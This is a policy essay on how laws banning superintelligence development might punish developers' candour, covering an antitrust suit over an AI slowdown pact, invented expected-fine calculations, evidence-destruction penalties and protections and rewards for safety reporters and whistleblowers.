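AI companies can also get into legal trouble by saying they want to go slower. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the leading labs to coordinate limits on the rate of AI progress. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, publicly agreed the same day. On September 18, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly.

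*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no internal documents or confidential witnesses and relies instead on the executives' public statements. Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver" from antitrust law for certain safety conversations, and Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead anyway as proof of intent. They would have had less to quote if Amodei hadn't raised the legal question.

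The plaintiffs also cite a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. The statement asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). A legislature considering a ban would want to hear this from the people doing the work, but the lawsuit gives those employees a reason not to repeat it.

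Still, the case is a weaker example of punishing candor than it looks. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors, so if the executives' public exchange amounted to an agreement, it would be the offense itself, not just evidence of a private aim. Rivals who fixed prices in a newspaper shouldn't escape liability because they did it openly. The plaintiffs also accept that each company may slow down on its own, and that the companies may ask for an exemption or regulation.

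It is far from clear whether praising somebody's essay amounts to agreeing with competitors. The plaintiffs also have trouble showing harm. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), they argue that subscribers will pay the same price for a product that improves more slowly, but concede that the effect hasn't yet shown up in what the companies sell. The companies' responses were due on October 14 and 15, and the court scheduled the first case conference for December 23. As of early October, the judge had not certified a class of subscribers.

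### What candor costs

Suppose that the two developers that both want superintelligence would each be fined 10 percent of turnover if convicted, and that prosecutors have an 80 percent chance of convicting the candid company and a 20 percent chance of convicting the quiet one. The candid company's expected fine is 8 percent of turnover (80 percent of 10) and the quiet company's is 2 percent. Candor therefore adds 6 percent of turnover to the expected fine, or £60 million for a company with a turnover of £1 billion.

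A legislature could reduce the difference in several ways. All the figures here are invented:

| Change to the law | Candid company's expected fine | Quiet company's expected fine | Cost of candor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% | 6% |
| Jurors may hold destroyed records against the quiet company, which raises its chance of conviction to 50 percent | 8% | 5% | 3% |
| Destroying records brings a separate fine of 20 percent of turnover, and prosecutors have a 30 percent chance of proving it | 8% | 8% | 0 |
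| A company that disclosed its aim before any investigation pays a quarter of the usual fine | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| The offense depends on conduct, and prosecutors have a 70 percent chance of proving it against either company | 7% | 7% | 0 |

The discount removes the disadvantage of candor but badly weakens the deterrent, because a company could announce that it was breaking the law and face only a quarter of the penalty. English courts reduce a sentence by up to a third for an early guilty plea, which is far too little to offset that disadvantage. A discount also makes more sense for a company that confesses and stops than for one that confesses and carries on.

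The two rules on destroyed records apply only if the quiet company destroyed something. A company that never wrote down its aim has no record of it to destroy, and no court could reasonably punish it for not creating one.

An offense based on conduct, such as an unlicensed training run, avoids this difficulty because the prosecutor doesn't need a record of anyone's aim. It would also let engineers at an innocent lab speculate about superintelligence without adding to the company's legal risk. But it would cover developers who did the same work for harmless reasons. A sensible compromise would be to use conduct to decide guilt and require proof of purpose only for the longest sentences. Candid records could still lead to a longer sentence, but a company could no longer avoid conviction by keeping quiet about its aims.

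### The penalty for concealing information

Clause 19 of ControlAI's draft covers lying and destroying or hiding required information, but its maximum sentence is two years, while the maximum for the main offense is life. An executive who thought the company's records would lead to a life sentence might risk another two years to destroy them.

The clause also covers only information under clauses 12 and 13, which deal with supplies of computing power and precautions against precursor skills, so a research roadmap or a memo would usually fall outside it. A preservation notice could cover those documents, but breaching one also carries a maximum sentence of two years.

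Prosecutors would have other options, however. Perverting the course of justice, an English offense that can include destroying evidence, carries a maximum sentence of life imprisonment. American federal law allows up to 20 years in prison for destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not begun. That matches the maximum in the American bill, so an executive there couldn't count on a lighter sentence for destroying the evidence than for the offense it would have proved. ControlAI could also raise the maximum sentence in clause 19 and extend the clause to research plans.

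### Protecting safety reports

Warnings from a developer's own safety staff are probably the records most worth protecting. If any written warning might be used as evidence at a criminal trial, managers will prefer to hear warnings in person or not at all.

American courts already handle one version of this problem. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff generally can't use a company's repairs after an accident to prove that the company was at fault, because otherwise companies might leave the hazard in place. Aviation regulators go further by letting pilots report many unintentional violations in confidence to a system that NASA runs, and a prompt report usually spares them a penalty.

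Neither model could cover every safety report under a ban. If the law requires recklessness, a warning that managers read and ignored is the best evidence of it, and excluding that warning would protect the people the law is meant to punish. A better rule would protect a report only if the company sent it to the regulator promptly and acted on it, so prosecutors could still use reports that managers withheld or ignored.

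Clause 23 of the British draft takes a similar approach. It would require the government to create a self-reporting scheme within six months of the bill becoming law. The scheme would help a lab that had taken the prescribed measures and then found that its chemistry model was unexpectedly good at hacking. It would not help a company that admitted it was deliberately building superintelligence, whose cooperation would count only at sentencing.

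### Protecting and paying whistleblowers

The self-reporting scheme must also reduce the liability of anyone who gives useful information about another person's offense before coming under investigation. An engineer who had worked on a prohibited project could report the company and expect a lighter penalty. Waiting is risky because the engineer can no longer qualify once under investigation.

Clause 24 requires a separate scheme for whistleblowers, with secure and anonymous ways to contact law enforcement, existing employment protections and new criminal penalties for retaliation. The scheme's stated purpose is again to encourage reports of "accidental or unintended" events. This limit is odd because the most valuable whistleblower would report a deliberate project. Elsewhere, the clause refers to people reporting offenses in general, so the regulations could probably cover deliberate projects,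 but the drafters should make this explicit. They should also extend the clause's immunity to the main offenses, which it doesn't clearly cover.

In the United States, the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect employees who disclose violations of federal law during AI development, according to the AI Whistleblower Initiative. That would include violations of a federal ban. But protection from dismissal won't persuade people to report violations if they think reporting is pointless. In a survey by the same group, every respondent from a frontier lab had little or no confidence that the government would understand their concerns and act on them, according to Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. Respondents to such a survey may be unusually worried or distrustful, but a regulator would still need staff who could understand a research plan.

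ControlAI's draft offers whistleblowers no rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays them 10 to 30 percent of the money it collects in cases above $1 million, and some evidence suggests that payment works. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where federal law often rewards them, and 14 percent in other industries. The gap is large, although health care may differ from other industries in other ways.

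Ten percent of a £100 million fine would be £10 million, which might tempt even a well-paid AI researcher, though some own shares worth more. A badly designed reward could also discourage candor further, because employees would stop making loose remarks about superintelligence if their colleagues could earn money by reporting them. The regulator should pay for evidence of what the company did or planned to do, such as a budget or a record of a prohibited run.

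### The cost of silence

Developers can answer the objection that intent tests punish candor by pointing out that silence also hurts them. Labs announce grand aims to attract researchers and investors, as their mission statements and investor pitches show. In the invented example, a company would keep stating its aim despite the risk of a fine if the stated aim was worth more to it than 6 percent of turnover.

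This reply is much stronger today than under a ban. Few pension funds would invest in a company that announced a plan to commit a serious crime, and most researchers would rather not work for one. Stating the aim publicly would then bring a company far less money and talent, so the expected fine would probably be enough to stop the company from doing so.

Hiding the aim from staff would still hinder the work, because people can't easily work toward a goal they don't know about. Suppose ten people at the quiet company have to know the real aim, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is about 65 percent. If a report raises the chance of conviction from 20 to 80 percent, the quiet company's overall chance of conviction is about 59 percent, and the cost of candor falls from 6 percent of turnover to about 2 percent.

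The company could tell fewer people, but most of its researchers would then be choosing experiments without knowing what the experiments were for. That would probably slow the project, which supporters of a ban would welcome even if nobody caught the company.
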